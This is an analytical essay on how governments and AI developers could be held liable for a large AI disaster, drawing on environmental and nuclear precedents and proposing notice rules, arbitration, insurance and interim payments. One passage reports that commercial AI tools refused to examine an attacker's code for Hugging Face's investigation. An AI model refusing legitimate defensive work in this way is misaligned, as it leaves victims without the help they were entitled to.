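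AI developers also keep records that no chemical company had. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts of its models' work for further intrusions. With a full record, a court could trace the harm step by step, and a claimant would not have to rely on inference as Britain did in the Corfu Channel case.

But the developer decides who sees the records. According to the state's complaint, OpenAI answered a subpoena from California's attorney general with mostly public information, blog posts and redacted documents. Anthropic's first search missed one of its four incidents. A public monitoring station on the Rhine took the samples that tied the pollution to Sandoz, so nobody had to rely on the company. AI has no comparable station, and the victims Anthropic contacted in July would not have known whom to blame if it had not told them.

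The records also cover only what the developer controls, and some developers publish their models for anyone to copy and change. Tran imagines a firm in South-East Asia that uses an open American model to build a medical chatbot that gives patients bad advice. The local firm is the obvious defendant, but it is unsettled whether the American developer owes anything. Unlike the chemicals that killed the eels in the Rhine, which came from a single warehouse, the harm in the $300 billion scenario could involve thousands of such firms, each with few assets and a good argument that someone else was at fault.

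The disaster could also have sources in several countries. A developer in one might train a model that a company in a second runs on servers in a third. Each government would say the others had been better placed to prevent the harm. The judges in the 2025 climate opinion did not accept that other contributing causes excuse a state, which would help a claimant. But the International Court of Justice will not decide a case if it would first have to rule on the conduct of a state that has not consented to its jurisdiction. For that reason, it declined in 1995 to decide Portugal's case against Australia over a treaty about East Timor, whose lawfulness depended on Indonesia's conduct.

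Unlike Hungary, affected governments could threaten to ban the company's products. Aurul sold nothing in Hungary that the government could ban, while AI developers want customers almost everywhere. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that OpenAI sent a senior executive to apologise to Australian parliamentarians. The prospect of losing customers probably helps explain the apology. The threat of a ban would work best on a financially healthy company facing a moderate bill, because a bankrupt developer has no future sales to protect.

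The dependence also runs the other way, because a government cleaning up after a disaster might need state A's models and engineers just when it was considering a claim. When Hugging Face tried to investigate the July intrusion, the commercial AI tools it used refused to examine the attacker's code because they could not tell a victim from an attacker. It turned to an open Chinese model, which reviewed more than 17,000 actions, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. China's restrictions on Australian barley and wine in 2020 suggest how much a government can risk by accusing a large trading partner.

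Fear of setting a precedent could matter more for AI than it did after Chernobyl, at least between the two leading countries. If the United States won compensation from China for an AI accident, any country later harmed by an American model could cite the ruling. China would face the same risk if it won compensation from the United States. Most of the 30 states in the scenario would have no leading developer to protect. Like Austria in 1986, they could claim without fearing the precedent but would have no court to hear the claim. The United States and China could agree to create a court for claims between them, as the United States and Canada did over Trail, but those two countries were close allies.

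## Arrangements that would have to exist before an AI disaster

Canada and the United States designed their tribunal after fumes from the Trail smelter had been damaging American farms for about ten years. After an AI disaster, victims could not count on a similar agreement, because the source state would already know how much it could save by refusing. Governments would do better to settle five things in advance: prompt notice and preserved evidence, consent to a court's jurisdiction, insurance or reserves, interim payments, and a duty on each government to pay its own people first. Of these, only consent to jurisdiction strictly depends on the country that hosts the developer. Other countries could introduce much of the rest themselves, often as a condition of selling AI in their markets.

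### Prompt notice and preserved evidence

Australia learned of the Medicare intrusion after 84 days, and no treaty obliged OpenAI or the US government to tell it sooner. The 1986 convention on early notification covers only nuclear accidents.

Britain has proposed part of an equivalent for AI. On 30 November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for international agreement on four guardrails: humans should be able to notice when AI goes wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check developers' work, and AI should serve the public good (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Burnham wants to turn these into a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The announcement sets no deadline for reporting AI incidents and does not mention liability or compensation.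 Britain also plans to seek this agreement before it passes its own AI law (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026), so a long negotiation could leave it without an agreement or a law.

To help claimants, a rule would have to be more exact. It could require a developer to tell the victims and their governments within 24 hours of discovering an intrusion. The developer would also have to keep the version of the model involved, its instructions and the full log of what it did, and give a copy to a neutral body. If records went missing, a court could presume that they would have supported the claimant.

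In the Medicare case, a 24-hour notification rule would have got the warning to Australia by mid-August instead of 10 September. But OpenAI had already taken up to eight weeks to notice the intrusion, and the rule would not have shortened that delay. Developers would therefore also have to be required to search their records regularly. Anthropic, for example, searched its own only after OpenAI's admission.

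Records are of little use if a court cannot obtain them. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022, would have let judges order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems suspected of causing damage, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. Once a victim had shown that a company was at fault, a judge could also in some circumstances have presumed that the fault led to what the AI did, unless the company proved otherwise. This presumption of causality would have helped a claimant who could prove neglect but not that it had made any difference, as in the fertiliser plant example. It would have applied only to claims against companies, not states.

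The Commission formally withdrew its proposed AI liability directive in October 2025 because it expected no agreement (EAPIL, *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, 2025). One parliamentary committee had called the directive premature and unnecessary. US Vice-President JD Vance had criticised European regulation just before the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw the proposal, but the proposal was already in difficulty, according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). The intrusions of 2026 revived the debate, and *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for legislation and a dispute over who should be responsible for harm during testing. European lawmakers remain divided, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

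Somebody also has to receive the notices and keep the evidence. The newsletter The Option Space argues that governments could agree the Chernobyl conventions within months because the IAEA already existed, with technical experts and treaty lawyers whom both Cold War blocs trusted. AI has no body with that standing. Britain has offered other countries the expertise of its AI Security Institute, but the institute would be an awkward choice to keep the evidence because it was among the organisations that reported incidents that summer, according to Britain's AI minister (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*).

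A developer that reports an incident quickly gives its opponents their first piece of evidence, so it may be tempted to wait. The penalty for reporting late has to outweigh that temptation. For example, if the law capped a developer's liability, a developer that reported late could lose the cap.

Full records alone would not make a claim against the source state worth much. In the $300 billion scenario, a government that lost $12 billion had a claim on state A worth $0.24 billion. If better evidence raised its chance of proving a breach from 0.4 to 0.6, the claim would still be worth only $0.36 billion, because the government would probably have no court to hear it.

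### Consent to a court

If state A had agreed in advance to arbitration, the same claim would be worth $1.2 billion.

An AI treaty could copy the arbitration rule in the 1976 Rhine convention, which let an affected state start an arbitration even if the other side refused to take part. The treaty would also have to deal with withdrawal. Colombia left the Pact of Bogotá days after losing a case, and the United States withdrew its general consent to the International Court of Justice while Nicaragua was suing it. An AI treaty could keep a state bound for five years after it withdraws, which would at least prevent it from escaping its obligations by leaving once a disaster looked likely.

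The United States and China, which host the leading AI developers, would be hard to persuade to sign because they would expect to be defendants more often than most countries. Tran thinks their rivalry will make any agreement on liability or insurance hard to reach, because each wants to keep its advantage and has reason to distrust the other. Nuclear liability is not an encouraging precedent, since China still belongs to neither of the two main systems. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain's more modest plan also needs the support of both countries.

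The strongest reason for a state that hosts AI developers to accept such an arrangement is that it could also be a victim. American companies use Chinese open models, and Chinese companies could be harmed by an American model, so each government might want a court where it could claim against the other. The Trail arbitrators relied on much the same reasoning, but their case involved friendly neighbours and small sums. The United States and China might find it easier to sign a treaty that capped what a state could owe, though the cap would make the treaty less valuable to other countries.

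Affected states can solve part of the problem by getting consent to arbitration from the developer instead of its government. A country could let a company sell AI there only if it agreed to arbitrate claims for damage in that country. A 1958 convention generally requires courts in more than 170 states, including the United States and China, to enforce foreign arbitration awards, although those two countries apply it only to disputes they regard as commercial. Victims would then have a tribunal and a way to collect from the developer's assets abroad. But this would not make the developer's home state answer for bad supervision, and developers might leave a small country's market rather than agree.

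State A's own legislature could also open its courts. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a model bill for American states, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026). It applies if the victims live in the state, if some of the harm happens there, or if the model was available or accessed there. Under that wording, a Kenyan hospital could sue under a Californian version of the law if the developer's model was on sale in California. The bill also overrides contracts that limit liability or force customers into arbitration, which would have removed the obstacle Delta faced after the CrowdStrike outage. However, it does not stop a judge from sending the case abroad, as happened after Bhopal.

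The bill's definition of catastrophic harm may also exclude some foreign victims. It covers 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, property damage above $1 billion within a year, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The definition of critical infrastructure comes from the USA PATRIOT Act and concerns systems vital to the United States. If a model shut down banks in 30 other countries without killing anyone or damaging much property, the developer could argue that the law did not apply. Legislators could fix this in one sentence, but they are unlikely to unless foreign governments ask.

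### Insurance or reserves

A tribunal cannot help much if the defendant is insolvent, as Hungary learned after Baia Mare. The developer in the scenario can pay only 20 cents for each dollar of loss. Of the two main proposals for strict liability, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) would cap what a developer owes and require it to insure that amount, as nuclear operators must. The other, the Future of Life Institute's bill, has no cap and no duty to insure.

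| Question | Trout | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|
| When does it apply? | After an event that caused, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses | After catastrophic harm, as the bill defines it |
| Must victims prove fault? | No | No |
| Who is liable? | The developer alone | Every frontier developer that contributed, each for the whole loss |
| Is there a cap? | Yes, well above what the developer could pay itself | No |
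| Is insurance compulsory? | Yes | No |
| Who covers the rest? | Possibly the government | Nobody |

Trout mentions $200 billion as a level above which raising the cap would probably not make developers more careful. If the developer in the scenario carried that much insurance, victims would receive 67 cents on the dollar, and the state that lost $12 billion would get $8 billion instead of $2.4 billion. That payment would fall to $6 billion if state A's own people had lost another $100 billion. Either sum is several times what guaranteed access to a court would add.

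The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that victims "can't prove what they can't see", because only a few laboratories hold the evidence. Its bill solves that problem, but a developer with $60 billion can still pay only $60 billion. Making several developers liable together would help if the model was built on another company's work. With three such developers of the same size, victims would get 60 cents on the dollar. The bill also covers companies that control a developer's day-to-day work, but not passive investors. If Esmeralda had run Aurul's operations, such a rule would have prevented it from escaping liability merely by saying that the mine belonged to Aurul, but both companies were insolvent.

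The usual objection to caps is that they leave victims without full compensation, and in Trout's version of the scenario victims lose a third of their money. Trout replies that a company's assets already cap what it can pay, so a higher, insured limit is an improvement. This holds for the developer in the scenario, but a fixed limit could protect a developer that belongs to a much richer company. Legislators could avoid this by setting the cap at $200 billion or the developer's total assets, whichever is higher.

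It is more doubtful that anyone would sell the insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers expect existing policies to cover most or all of the AI losses seen so far, but those losses have been small. Natural catastrophes worldwide cost insurers roughly $140 billion in 2024, so $200 billion of cover for a single company would be extraordinary. The premium is also hard to set. If the yearly chance of a full payout were one in a thousand, the expected cost would be $200 million a year, and at one in a hundred it would be $2 billion. Nobody knows which figure is closer, and Trout notes that insurers charge extra for uncertainty.

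Governments handled the same problem with nuclear power by building up cover in layers. According to Tran, American reactor operators in 1957 had to buy about $60 million of private insurance, backed by federal money. Under the Paris Convention, private insurance now provides at least €700 million, the state where the plant stands another €500 million, and the member states together €300 million. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes a weakness of the American system, which caps liability at the most insurance the industry can obtain. An accident could easily cost more than that.

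Rival developers could provide another layer of compensation. A post on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) notes that no single firm could pay for a sufficiently large catastrophe, and proposes that competing firms share the liability that remains. For comparison, it puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. American reactor owners already have a similar arrangement, under which all of them must contribute after a serious accident at any one plant. Such a rule would give AI companies a reason to worry about one another's safety, but it would also make careful companies pay for a reckless one.

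If private cover still fell short, state A could guarantee the rest. Tran objects that this would leave the profits with the companies and the losses with taxpayers. The objection is fair, but the guarantee would help foreign victims because state A would in effect have agreed to pay without anyone proving it had done wrong. The law would have to give foreign victims the same rights as state A's own citizens, as the nuclear conventions do. Otherwise state A's legislators might reserve the money for voters.

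A developer that cannot buy insurance could build up a reserve instead. Saving $60 billion at $2 billion a year would take 30 years, which is too slow to replace insurance for a new and fast-growing company. The developer should keep any reserve in a separate trust that its lenders cannot claim. If the developer is insured, victims should be able to claim directly from the insurer even if the developer is bankrupt, and the policy should not exclude cyber-attacks that the insurer might call acts of war.

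Insurance can also reduce the chance of a disaster. Trout suspects that the most successful developers may be those that most underestimate the danger, and a premium would make them pay now for part of the harm they risk. The nuclear industry's insurers inspect plants and advise operators, and Trout expects AI insurers to do the same. Ramakrishnan (2026) is more pessimistic about liability, calling it inadequate by itself and "in certain respects perverse". Society depends on developers to discover the risks of their own models, so Ramakrishnan wants regulators or neutral experts to check that they do, before any damage occurs.

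### Interim payments that waive no rights

Even a well-insured claim can take years, and claimants who need money sooner may accept bad terms, as Japan did in 1955 when it gave up its fishermen's future claims.

An interim payment gives claimants money without requiring them to give up their legal claims. European law already requires airlines to make such payments. After a fatal crash, the airline must advance at least 16,000 Special Drawing Rights (more than $20,000) for each passenger who died, within 15 days of identifying the person entitled to the money. The payment is not an admission of liability, and the airline can deduct it from the final compensation.

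An AI insurer could be required, on the same terms, to pay out 10 cents per dollar of documented loss, with payment due within 90 days. The state that lost $12 billion would receive $1.2 billion, enough to keep hospitals and small firms going, and could still sue for the rest.

The rule has to exist beforehand because a payer gets little from paying without a release from legal claims. The COVAX programme, which Tran cites as a model, compensated people in poorer countries for serious injuries from COVID-19 vaccines without asking them to prove fault, and it reached places with weak courts or none. But even this programme required people who took the money to give up their right to sue.

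Early payments can also be unfair to people who discover their losses late. Paying 10 cents on the dollar for $300 billion of losses would use up $30 billion, half of what the developer in the scenario has. If total losses later turned out to be $700 billion, the remaining $30 billion would cover at most 7.5 cents on the dollar of the other $400 billion. Whoever runs the scheme should therefore keep the first payments small and pay more as the total becomes clearer. With $200 billion of insurance, this risk would be much smaller.

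### Governments that pay first and recover later

When a government considers claiming compensation from another state, the losses at stake are usually the victims' rather than its own. Requiring it to compensate the victims first would put its own money at stake.

After Chernobyl, West Germany compensated its own victims under its Atomic Energy Act. A similar law for AI disasters would also need to transfer each victim's claim against the developer to the government, up to the amount the government has paid. A clinic that lost $40,000 would be unlikely to sue a foreign AI company, but a government that had compensated 200,000 clinics and shops for losses of that size would hold claims worth $8 billion and could afford lawyers and experts in state A.

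How much a government recovered would still depend on the other arrangements. If it paid out the full $12 billion, it would get $2.4 billion back from an uninsured developer, and its taxpayers would bear the remaining $9.6 billion. If the developer had the $200 billion policy, taxpayers would bear $4 billion.

The government should take over victims' claims only to the extent that it has paid them. After Bhopal, an Indian law gave the government the exclusive right to represent the victims, and the government settled for far less than it had claimed. Victims whose government pays half their loss should keep the right to claim the other half themselves.

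Poor countries could not finance such a duty alone. The obvious answer is a pooled fund, but Tran doubts that rivals would agree to one, and disputes over the nuclear conventions suggest that countries without an AI industry would resist paying for other countries' risks. The international oil spill funds collect contributions from companies that receive oil by sea in member states, so they do not need the consent of the country where a tanker is registered. Governments could similarly collect a small levy on AI services sold in their own countries and pool the proceeds. American and Chinese companies would then contribute through their foreign sales even if neither government joined. The levy would partly fall on customers, and the fund would probably be far too small for a $300 billion loss. Even with their supplementary layer, the oil funds can provide only about $1 billion for a spill.

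### The case for relying on voluntary payment

All this would take years to negotiate and might never happen. The 2003 Kyiv protocol on industrial accidents has still not entered into force, and the AI Liability Directive was abandoned three years after the Commission proposed it. Companies can move faster when no legislature has to vote. In December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the firms that signed ten principles for responsible AI, about two months after talks began (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). Sandoz settled without a judgment or any need to prove that it was at fault. Developers that do not fear strict liability may also be more willing to admit what their models have done.

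Legal awards have also been small. The Trail and Costa Rican awards were each under 6 per cent of the claim, while the voluntary payment Japan received covered 28 per cent of its estimated loss. A government might therefore reasonably prefer a quick voluntary payment to a lawsuit.

But much of the difference comes from rules about which losses count, such as the one that excluded the traders' losses in the Trail Smelter case. A treaty or insurance policy can settle such questions beforehand. The 1997 amendment to the Vienna Convention did this for the cost of preventive measures after a nuclear accident. An AI agreement could, for example, let a hospital recover the cost of switching off a system on official advice, even if the system later turns out to have been safe.

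Compensation that depends on goodwill can be too low, and it can also be unenforceable or never offered. The Marshall Islanders could not enforce the awards that their fund was too small to pay, and the companies behind the 2026 intrusions do not appear to have announced any payments, although the sums would have been tiny. Canada did better over Cosmos 954, when the Soviet Union had accepted strict liability in advance. This single case is weak evidence that a known legal duty improves settlement terms even when nobody goes to court.

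Voluntary payment is probably good enough for minor incidents, and a developer that wants to keep its customers has reason to offer it. It is least dependable after a catastrophe, when even a willing developer would not have enough money and state A's own voters would want to be paid first.
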